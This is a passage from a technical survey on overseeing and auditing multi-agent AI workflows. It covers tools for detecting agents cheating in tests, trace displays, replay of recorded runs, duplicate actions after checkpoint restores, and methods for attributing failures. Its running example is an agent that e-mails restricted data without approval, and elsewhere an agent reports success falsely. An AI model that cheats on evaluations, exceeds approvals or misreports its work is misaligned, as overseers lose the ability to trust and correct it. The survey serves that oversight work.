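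The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built its own tool to find cheating in tests of agents. The tool's reviewing models return a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI combines the scores of several reviewers and, in one set of results, counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces false alarms from a single reviewer but can remove a correct finding. If three reviewers gave 9, 3 and 2, the average would be 4.7 and CAISI would not count the case, even if the first reviewer had found something the others missed.

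Transect, which AISI developed with a researcher at Meridian Labs, applies such labels inside a single run and lines them up with recorded events. In the run that produced the machine-learning paper, a model sorted the main agent's 580 outputs into categories of research work and labelled only two as forming hypotheses. The agent may have had few ideas of its own, or the labelling model may have overlooked ideas in outputs that mainly did something else, since each output could have only one label. The model labelled every output five times and gave 82% of them the same label every time, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that consistent labels can still be wrong.

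Subagents' labels need particular care because Transect bases them on what the main agent asked for. A subagent told to "send the report to staff" would get a label to that effect even if it also wrote to the consultancy.

Transect's display of shared files is more useful for governance. It showed 922 cases in which one session in the run opened a file that another had written, including 346 between subagents. A similar display could show a compliance officer which agents had opened files from the wrong side of an information barrier. Transect's display does not show whether an agent used what it read. The tool also missed some files that agents opened through shell commands, as well as messages they sent directly, so two agents may have had contact even if the display shows none.

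### Do better displays help people find errors?

Three recent studies compared a new display with ordinary logs or an existing viewer. One of them, *From Watching to Steering* (2026), used ten multiple-choice questions about real coding sessions to test a display called VibeTrace.

| Display and measure | Logs or existing viewer | New display |
|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI: questions answered correctly | 80% | 93% |
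| AgentGUI: average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| AgentStepper: median score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| AgentStepper: bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| VibeTrace: questions answered correctly | 76% | 95% |

All the differences favour the new display, but the researchers were testing their own tools, and the most important comparisons used small samples. The AgentGUI study had eight participants, and one score of 50% with the older viewer contributed to the difference in accuracy. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant improvement for each of their two bugs. For each bug, one of six people found it with ordinary logs, compared with three of five with AgentStepper. But Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.24, so the difference could easily be chance.

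*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its three experiments each had twelve participants and used an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, participants supervised the agent using its usual list of steps and summaries. One participant asked for a food order and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The browser showed only two, but the participant believed the log. On a harder task, calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result.

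The second experiment compared three kinds of summary, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. This is worrying for anyone checking the quarterly report, because every step in that run looks reasonable too.

People did best with a summary that set out the task's requirements, so the researchers built a new interface around those requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third experiment, participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). Faster reviews with similar accuracy could still be worthwhile for a company, but reviewers who are more confident when they miss an error are less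 likely to ask for a second opinion.

Outside experiments, people may not read the whole display. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with seventeen developers, who mostly made spot checks instead of reviewing everything. It also summarises a small study in which four engineers paid less attention as the task went on.

None of these studies asked people to find policy violations, and no published study appears to have measured how much a display helps with that. A company could test this itself by giving compliance staff recorded runs, some with planted violations, and measuring how many violations they find, how many compliant runs they flag and how long they take.

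### Showing whether an action was authorised

Most of these displays are for debugging, which means finding out why something failed or took too long. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did* (2026), which is typical of commercial products, explains how to read a transcript turn by turn and investigate errors, slow turns and unusual costs. The e-mail at *s*₇ would look fine in such a display, because the tool returned "Delivered" after 2.8 seconds without an error.

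Someone checking authorisation needs the log's added fields for authority, approval and policy version. The software described in Binalyze's *AI Agent Events*, which collects evidence from computers, comes closer to providing them. It gathers approval states along with prompts and tool calls, so an investigator can see whether a user approved an action. The approval alone doesn't show whether the user had the authority to give it, or saw the outside address first.

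A missing approval is also harder to see than a bad action. An ordinary display lists what happened, and nothing happened between *s*₆ and *s*₇. To show the gap, the display has to list what the policy requires. For the e-mail, it could show the restricted table from *s*₄, the outside address from *s*₇, and an empty field for the approval that should have come between them. The manager could then find the violation without reading the other steps.

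## How faithfully can a recorded run be replayed?

A reader of the quarterly-report trace can see that the e-mail at *s*₇ went out without approval. Reading alone doesn't show whether a corrected policy engine would have stopped it, or whether the agents would send it again tomorrow. To find out, someone has to rerun at least part of the workflow. People call all of these activities "replay", although each supports a different conclusion.

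| Kind of replay | What runs again | What it guarantees | Governance question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | No action can happen a second time | Did the recorded run break the rule? |
| Rerun with recorded responses | The software around the models and tools | The software gets the same responses as before | Would a new control have stopped this action? |
| Live rerun | The models, and often the tools | Nothing about matching the original | How often would the agents break the rule now? |

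In a rerun with recorded responses, the workflow's software runs again, but each call to a model or tool returns the stored response. An investigator could put a new policy engine in front of the e-mail tool and see whether it blocks the message to the consultancy. Such a rerun wouldn't test a new prompt, because no model would run.

A live rerun tests the models. Suppose a company's workflow broke a rule, and the company reruns it 100 times with an e-mail tool that sends nothing. If 30 of the reruns break the rule, the company can estimate that between 22% and 40% of such runs would break it. The company cannot use a compliant rerun as a defence, because the original run still broke the rule.

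*PACE* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' use of tools. Its standard replay uses stored model outputs and succeeds only if every deterministic field, including the policy decisions, matches the recorded run. *PACE* reports a rerun with live models separately, as a "non-deterministic replication".

*Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a perfect match with recorded responses as internal consistency, which doesn't show that the outside world is still the same. A match also doesn't show that the responses were true. If the ledger tool wrongly labelled its table "public", every replay will reproduce the wrong label, just as a hash chain would preserve it.

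### The replay modes of NovaFabric

NovaFabric, the open-source recorder from an earlier section, offers five replay modes. In a report of October 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels only one of them experimental:

| Mode | What it does | Runs the recorded program? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Shows the recorded steps | No | Works today |
| Semantic | Scores recorded responses by the similarity of their text | No | Works today |
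| Exact | Checks whether the record has a fixed software environment and a random seed for every model call | No | Works today |
| Mocked | Runs the program with recorded responses from models and MCP tools | Yes | Works today |
| Intervention | Runs the program with a changed model response | Yes | Experimental |

Two of the mode names are misleading. Semantic mode compares wording, so "the manager has approved this" and "the manager has not approved this" would score as very similar. Exact mode only reports whether a run is eligible for exact repetition, without repeating it. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's paper from September, both modes ran the agent again with live models. An auditor who receives an "exact replay" report therefore needs to know which version of NovaFabric produced it.

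The September paper also tested mocked mode on ten recorded runs of an agent workflow that decides whether to release software. None of the replays called a live model, but only two of the ten finished within five minutes. NovaFabric supplied the stored model responses but not the stored tool responses, so the other eight replays tried to reach real servers and got stuck. The replay's own results wrongly counted the tool calls as served from the record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has corrected that count, and the October version supplies stored results for MCP tools and, as an experimental feature, for some other tools. Nobody has published a repeat of the test, so the share of replays that would now finish is unknown.

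A replay that reaches live tools could send the quarterly report a second time. So when NovaFabric can't answer a call from the record, it classifies the call by its possible effects and runs it only if the operator has permitted that class of effect. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so an investigator should still run the replay on a machine that can't reach the mail server.

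By default, the October version also stops with an error if the program makes a call with no stored response or leaves a stored response unused. This prevents a replay from departing from the record unnoticed. But if a new policy engine blocks the e-mail at *s*₇, the stored response "Delivered" goes unused, and NovaFabric should report a divergence. The investigator hoped for this result, so someone has to check where a replay stopped before calling it a failure.

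Replaying a run also requires more data than reading its record does. At NovaFabric's lower recording levels, some tool results are stored only as hashes, and a replay can't recover the revenue table from its hash. A company that follows OpenTelemetry's default and leaves message contents out of its traces will have the same problem, so it has to decide before an incident whether to store those contents elsewhere.

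### Why a live rerun diverges

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

A hosted service processes requests from many customers in batches. As Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay*, the model's calculations can depend on the size of the batch, and so on how busy the service is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. That token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Shah observed exact repetition from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Companies that use a hosted service can't arrange this, and some current models don't let the user set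 a temperature.

The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. If it updates the model without changing its name, a later rerun tests a different system. Recording the exact version lets an investigator detect the change, but doesn't make the old version available again.

External data changes too. If an accountant has corrected the ledger since the original run, a live query during replay will return different revenue figures, and the agents may behave differently for that reason alone. *Proof of Execution* sorts what a run depends on into three classes: deterministic calculations, which software can repeat; data that a recorder can save, such as the ledger's response; and changing inputs that nobody captured, which no replay can restore. A clock reading that a script used but didn't log would belong to the third class.

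*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends deciding in advance whether a rerun will query live tools or use frozen responses. Frozen responses remove the effect of changed data, but a live model may make a request that the original agents never made. If the finance agent now requests revenue by region instead of by product, the record contains no matching response. The experimenter can then stop the replay, or supply a response and state that it is invented.

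With several agents, timing is another source of divergence. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proves by induction when a replay of recorded events must end in the same state. If *R*ₖ is the state after *k* events and *f* is a deterministic function that processes the next event *e*ₖ₊₁, then

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*R*ₖ, *e*ₖ₊₁).

The same starting state and the same events in the same order therefore give the same result. The proof fails if the order isn't fixed. For example, if the orchestrator starts five subagents at once and adds their replies to its context as they arrive, the replies can arrive in 5! = 120 different orders, and each gives the model a different input. A recorder has to store the actual order, and the replay software has to enforce it even if another reply is ready sooner.

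### Measuring how closely runs match

Most live reruns can't reproduce a run exactly, so Shah reports an action-match rate, the share of actions that come out the same. This rate is more informative than calling a run "reproducible", but the chance of at least one mismatch grows with the number of steps. If each of 30 steps has an independent 98% chance of matching, all 30 will match in only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of reruns.

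The rate also depends on what one compares. For *k* runs of the same case, Khatchadourian picks one run *r* as the reference and calculates

*A* = (number of other runs that match *r*) / (*k* − 1).

Two runs might "match" if they reach the same decision, use the same set of tools, call them in the same order, pass the same arguments, or also receive the same results. For the e-mail rule, the comparison has to include arguments, because the consultancy's address is one of them.

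How repeatable an agent appears can depend heavily on whether one compares its decisions or its tool calls. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every repetition for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. On another task, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools more often than its decision, in 92% of cases compared with 86%.

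In one case, an agent handled a trade recorded at a negative price. All three runs ended in the decision "quarantine", but only one called the tool that refers the problem to a person. If a policy required that referral, two of the three runs would have broken it, and comparing only the decisions would not have revealed this. The runs may not have agreed on the decision either, because the test software also recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer.

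These models are now old, and the percentages for hosted and local models aren't comparable, because Khatchadourian ran each case three times on hosted models and eight times on local ones. A case counts as repeated only if all its runs agree, so more runs mean more chances to disagree. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, and eight runs with probability 43%.

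A partial replay can reduce the variation. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. They reran each task three times entirely live and three times with their software SymTrace, which supplied recorded responses up to a chosen step and then let the system continue live.

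| Result | Complete live rerun | Recorded start, then live |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reproduced the original failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three runs | 41.42% | 52.43% |

SymTrace checks each request against the record before it supplies a response, and stops at the first mismatch. Even with this control over the earlier steps, only 80.78% of continuations reproduced the failure. All three attempts succeeded for 52.43% of failures, close to the 53% expected if the attempts were independent and each had an 80.78% chance of success. This suggests that the misses were spread across the failures instead of coming from a few unusual ones, so an engineer who reproduces a failure once may not reproduce it on the next attempt.

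Luan and colleagues guarantee a faithful replay only for the part of the run before the chosen step, and only if the surrounding software is deterministic and someone has reset or isolated any relevant outside systems. For example, if the failed run had already changed a customer's order on a website, replaying the agents' messages wouldn't change it back.

### Turning an incident into a regression test

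After an incident, a company usually changes some code and wants to know whether the change would have prevented the harm. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for checking this. Developers mark each point where the agent calls a model or tool, or chooses which part of the program runs next. Chronicle stores the input and output at each point. In *cut-point replay*, the developer picks some of these points to run with new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded outputs for the rest.

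In one example, a trading agent is asked to sell about $1,000 of stock. It passes 1,000 to the order tool, which reads this as the number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. To test a fix, Chronicle supplies the model's recorded first response, so the tool receives the same faulty order again. The tool and the steps after it run live. The test fails if the order goes through, as it does with the old code, and passes when a new limit on the order's value makes the tool reject it. The developer can save this as a *regression test*, which runs after every later code change to check that the fault hasn't returned.

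Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including an excessive refund, an e-mail sent to too many people and a deleted production file. They compared cut-point replay with tests that replace every component with its recorded output. They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant, to see which ones the tests would detect.

| Result | Cut-point replay | Every component replaced |
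|---|---|---|
| Test fails on the faulty code | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Test passes on the corrected code | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Small code changes detected | 51 of 192 | 0 of 192 |

A test that replaces every component with its recorded output can't check the corrected tool, because it returns the recorded unsafe result without running that tool. The comparison therefore confirms the method's logic more than it measures performance against a serious alternative.

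The 141 undetected changes show how narrow a test from one incident is. None let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these changes, 110 either affected code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input unchanged. For example, if someone raised the trading limit from $10,000 to $100,000, the tool would still refuse the $190,000 order and the test would pass, even though the tool would now accept a $90,000 order. The other 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label.

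Chronicle also replayed each recording in full 20 times without divergence. The researchers used simulated models that always give the same response, so the result shows that the replay software works, but not that a live model would repeat itself. The incidents were also short, at three steps each, and the researchers wrote the faults, fixes and tests together. Chronicle can't yet record tool calls that run at the same time, which rules out many multi-agent workflows.

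In the quarterly report case, a developer could supply the recorded steps up to the mail agent's choice of recipients, then run a new policy engine live with a dummy e-mail tool. The test should pass only if the engine blocks the e-mail. The company would also need a recording in which a manager approved the e-mail, because an engine that blocked everything would pass the first test.

Chronicle checks that each marked point occurs as often as in the record, but it doesn't check the order of different points, which matters for this rule. If a code change moved the request for approval from before the e-mail to after it, the counts would stay the same and Chronicle would miss the mistake. To catch it, the developer would have to write the order into the test. Chawla and Koul say that a fingerprint of the sequence would detect such changes with little overhead, but the version they tested doesn't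 have one.

### Actions that a restored checkpoint cannot recall

An investigator can replay a run with dummy tools, but a company that restores a checkpoint to continue real work after a crash uses live ones. AGDebugger and many other systems can return agents to an earlier state, but this doesn't undo the agents' effects on the outside world. If an agent paid a supplier after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no memory of the payment and may pay again.

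Payment systems normally guard against duplicate payments with a unique reference number. If a program loses its connection and repeats exactly the same request, the bank recognises the number and ignores the duplicate. But a restored agent writes its request afresh and may choose a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. E-mail has even less protection, because the agent can reword the message and the recipient's mail server will deliver both versions.

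Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with simulated services and the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B. The agent carried out the action twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint, but in none of the ten trials without a restore. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%, and the researchers placed the checkpoints just before the action, where repetition is most likely. The test therefore shows that reference numbers chosen by an agent don't prevent duplicates, but it doesn't measure how often restored agents repeat actions in ordinary use. The researchers also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which ensures that an action happens exactly once.

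Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In two trials, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it a second time. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected the reused approval. The policy engine's state should also stay outside the checkpoint. If the company restored the state machine for the e-mail rule along with the agents, the state machine could go back from Restricted to Approved and let the e-mail out again.

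ACRFence is a design for separating a repeated action from a new one. A component between the agents and their tools records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with that record, ignoring details such as timestamps and reference numbers:

| New request after a restore | Response |
|---|---|
| Same action as before, perhaps in different words | Return the recorded result without acting again |
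| Different action, such as a payment to someone else | Block it, show the earlier action, and require an explicit new branch |
| Attempt to reuse a spent approval | Tell the agent before it makes the call |

If the mail agent tried to send the report to the same twelve people with a new greeting, ACRFence would return "Delivered" and send nothing. If the agent dropped the consultancy from the list, ACRFence should treat this as a different action, and someone would have to open a new branch. That person would also need to know that the eleven employees already have the report.

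Zheng and colleagues tested the problem but have not yet built or tested ACRFence. They acknowledge that the model that compares requests could misclassify them or be deceived. Errors in either direction would matter. For example, if the company owes a supplier two equal payments, the model might take the second for a repeat and return the first receipt. The supplier would then miss the second payment while the agent reported success.

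A simpler way to prevent some duplicates is to have ordinary software, instead of the agent, assign a reference number to each intended payment and store it outside the checkpoint. A restored agent would then resend the same number, and the bank could recognise the repeat. This wouldn't help with e-mail or other services that don't check for duplicates. For those, the company can keep its own list of completed actions and, before the run resumes, have a person compare it with what the agent is about to do.

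## What does changing one step and running again show?

To prevent another unapproved e-mail like the one in the quarterly-report run, a company has to decide whether to change the orchestrator's handover, the mail agent's instructions or the distribution list. In *what-if analysis*, an investigator changes one element of a recorded run and works out, or observes, how the run would then have gone. This can show whether a suspected step mattered, but the investigator first has to choose which step to test.

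### Finding the decisive step in a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a test of this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer research questions. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run after someone replaces the mistake at step *t* with a correct action. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

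*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the answer.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened with these corrections, without making them and rerunning the agents. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The definition of a decisive error is also hard to apply, because it assumes that the later steps adjust and become correct too. Taken literally, that makes even a harmless early mistake decisive, since the corrected later steps would make the run succeed anyway.

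GPT-4o named the responsible agent with 53.5% accuracy when given the whole log, and the responsible step with 14.2% accuracy when shown the log one step at a time. These were the best methods for each task. Random guessing would have found the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several current models in October. The table also includes two methods that use no language model, from *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026). The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 50.

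| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 12.5–13.5% | 3.5–5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| Always pick the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Small statistical model trained on the benchmark | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
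| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

(The ranges for GPT-4o depend on whether it received the correct answer to the research question.)

The percentages for GPT-5.6 Terra and the two Claude models are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs. If so, the best score on long runs would be 11 out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 58%. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would differ by only one run. The improvement since 2025 is probably real, but even the best models name the wrong step in about half of the short runs and more than half of the long ones.

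Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activations contain more information about the decisive step than their answers do. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise the labelled step. On short runs, the probe of a 7-billion-parameter model found the right step in 47.6% of cases, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when asked directly. But the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled examples from the benchmark. The small statistical model in the table was also trained on labelled examples, and it reached 36.5% using clues such as a step's position and length. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from patterns in where the labelled mistakes occur.

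### How reliable is the answer key?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, went back over 29 of the long runs and found the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

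The uncertain labels lower the scores. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. Ma and colleagues had a reason to find fault with such labels, because they were arguing for an alternative, but the original annotators also had doubts about them.

The quarterly-report run would be just as hard to label. One reader might blame the mail agent for sending the e-mail at *s*₇, another the orchestrator for handing over the full list at *s*₆, and a third the person who put an outside consultancy on the list. Correcting any one of these actions would have prevented the violation.

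### Editing a step and rerunning the agents

Ma and colleagues treat a blamed step as a hypothesis to test. Their software, DoVer, automates the kind of message editing that people do by hand in AGDebugger, and works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the failed run into *trials*, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected step and explains what went wrong there.
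3. The model writes a correction, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction it gave another agent.
4. DoVer restores the run to that point, inserts the correction, and lets the agents continue live. It does this three times to allow for chance.

A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two reruns but made little or no further progress. If they made clear progress without succeeding, the hypothesis is partly confirmed. Any other result is inconclusive, usually because the agents did not or could not carry out the correction.

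| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| General research, all levels (GAIA) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| General research, easiest level (GAIA) | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

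DoVer repaired about 18% to 28% of failed trials in the research tasks and 49% in the mathematics tasks, which used a different agent framework. It confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of the hypotheses.

The inconclusive cases were useful too. In one, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of these cases.

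The repair rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same trials would succeed if DoVer reran them from the same point with no correction. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. That comparison doesn't measure the luck of a second attempt. In the experiments with SymTrace in the previous section, about 19% of unedited continuations did not reproduce the original failure. If an unedited rerun succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance that at least two out of three succeed is

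3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

About 10% of hypotheses would then count as confirmed even if every correction were useless, compared with the 15% to 16% that DoVer confirmed on the harder tasks. The SymTrace experiments used different agents and tasks, so DoVer's true rate of lucky successes could be much lower or higher.

A refutation can also be wrong. If the mail agent's instructions were at fault but DoVer rewrote them badly, the rerun would fail and DoVer would wrongly rule them out as the cause. A successful correction shows that changing the step was enough to repair the run, but other changes might have worked equally well.

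Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found that conversations often have several points where changing one reply improves the result. They took 237 conversations in which a model did worse than it had when given the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and let the model answer the user's recorded messages again. In 151 conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result, and in 100 of those, replacements at several different points did. A run may therefore have no single decisive step.

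Li and colleagues' results also show that one rerun is not enough. They chose 60 of the replacements with the largest effects and repeated each twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

### Redrawing a step many times

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, the software from the previous section, measures the role of chance directly. To examine step *k*, it keeps all earlier steps as recorded and has the same model choose step *k* again from the same input. The agents then continue the run. The software repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run, in which the bad outcome happened.

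Redrawing a step varies only the random sampling, so it also provides the comparison needed to interpret DoVer's results. An investigator can redraw a step 50 times without a correction and 50 times with one, and attribute only the difference in results to the correction. Shah's software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier context, or switch to another model from that step on.

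Suppose an investigator redraws three steps of the quarterly-report run 50 times each, with an e-mail tool that sends nothing. These numbers are invented:

| Redrawn step | Reruns that broke the rule | Effect of redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₅, orchestrator writes the report | 31 of 50 | 0.38 |
| *s*₆, orchestrator hands over to mail agent | 30 of 50 | 0.40 |
| *s*₇, mail agent sends the e-mail | 49 of 50 | 0.02 |

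The step that broke the rule, *s*₇, has almost no effect, because the mail agent nearly always writes to all twelve addresses once it has been told to. The effect at *s*₅ is large, but that doesn't mean the wording of the report mattered. The agents make all later choices again after a redrawn step, so redrawing *s*₅ also redraws the handover at *s*₆.

Shah deals with this by blaming the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, called the *point of commitment*. Here it is *s*₆, the last step where choosing again often avoids the violation, so the company should look first at how the orchestrator chooses recipients.

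A weakness of this rule is that its answer can depend on the number of reruns. With 50 reruns, an effect of 0.02 at *s*₇ could easily be chance. But if 20 of 1,000 reruns were compliant, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.013 to 0.031. That excludes zero, so the point of commitment would move to *s*₇ even though the agents hadn't changed. An investigator can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to count.

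### When the harm needs two steps

Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading totals when two steps cause harm only in combination. Shah tests a simple artificial case with three steps. The outcome is bad only if the first and second steps both go wrong, as they did in the recorded run. The third step has no influence. When the software redraws either of the first two steps, that step goes wrong again with probability 0.3.

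Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves the first wrong, so the probability falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of joint work, solve the problem of double counting. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in *S* stay as recorded and the software redraws the rest:

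| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

One can go from "neither" to "both" by fixing the first step before the second or the other way round. If the first step comes first, it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of the two increases:

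φ₁ = ½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The second step also gets 0.455 by symmetry, so the two steps together account for the whole effect of 0.91. Using random samples, the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and roughly zero for the third.

The e-mail rule has the same structure, because a violation needs both a restricted read and an unapproved message. Suppose redrawn agents query the ledger 95% of the time, since the report needs revenue figures, but send the e-mail without approval only 30% of the time. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for the query and 0.68 for the e-mail. The query was just as necessary for the violation, but redrawing it would rarely change the outcome.

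Shapley values have practical problems in longer runs. A run with 7 steps has 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of steps to keep, and a run with 30 has over a billion, so the software has to sample. If it tried 100 random orders of the seven steps with 20 reruns for each set, it would need 16,000 reruns. Some sets also make little sense. For example, the software might keep the recorded e-mail but redraw the ledger query. If the finance agent doesn't query the ledger this time, the e-mail contains revenue figures that no agent has read.

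Shah validated the method only on artificial models in which he planted the causes himself, and the demonstrations with agents use mocked tools. These tests show that the calculations recover known answers, but not how well the method would explain a violation in a real workflow. Shah also recommends scoring outcomes with fixed rules where possible. For the e-mail rule, a company could use the state machine from an earlier section.

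### What tends to happen, and what would have happened this time

Redrawing a step answers an *interventional* question about what tends to happen if the agents choose again. A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened in one particular run if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had stayed the same. Suppose the ledger is offline one day in ten but was online on the day of the violation. The interventional answer averages over both kinds of day, while the counterfactual answer covers only a day when the ledger was online.

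*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) presents a way to answer questions about what would have happened if an agent had been given different instructions. The software makes each random choice by adding a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and taking the option with the highest total. If it saves these random numbers, it can reuse them with a different instruction.

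Suppose the mail agent chose between sending the report at once and asking a manager, and the company wants to know whether stating the rule in the agent's prompt would have helped. The numbers are invented, and a real model makes such a choice for every token:

| Option | Saved random number | Original probability | Original total | Probability with the rule in the prompt | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
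| Send at once | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.4 | −0.42 |
| Ask a manager | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.6 | −0.31 |

"Send at once" has the higher total with the original prompt, but "ask a manager" has the higher total when the prompt includes the rule, so the agent would have asked in this run. Fresh reruns would show only that the agent asks 60% of the time. If the saved number for sending had been 1.5 instead of 0.5, the new total for sending would have been 0.58, and the agent would have sent the report despite the rule.

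The answer also depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Two programs can give every option the same probability and still respond differently when those probabilities change. An investigator therefore needs both the saved random numbers and the method the agent's software used, and companies that use a hosted model generally have neither.

Chance events in the outside world are harder to hold fixed because nobody recorded them. Farzaneh and colleagues studied an agent that configures a mobile network, where the result depends on users' positions, signal quality and the timing of data traffic, all of which vary by chance. They trained a neural network to infer the probable conditions from the recorded measurements, then ran a simplified simulator with the inferred conditions and the new instruction.

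They could check the answers because their "real" network was a detailed simulation, which they could rerun with the same random seed. In 100 test cases, a language model compared three predicted reports with the true one. It chose the counterfactual prediction as the closest in 92 cases, a fresh run on the detailed simulation in 8, and a fresh run on the simplified simulator in none. The counterfactual prediction also had the lowest average error in predicted data speed, at 0.15 compared with 0.28 and 0.33 for the other two.

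Since the inferred conditions are uncertain, the method can also produce a set of possible reports instead of one. It adds a report if its quality is high enough and it differs enough from those already in the set, and stops when the best report is good enough. Farzaneh and colleagues choose these thresholds with *conformal calibration*, which tests them on cases with known answers. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the set should contain an acceptable report in at least 90% of cases. This guarantee holds with a probability the user chooses. If no thresholds pass the test, the method gives no answer.

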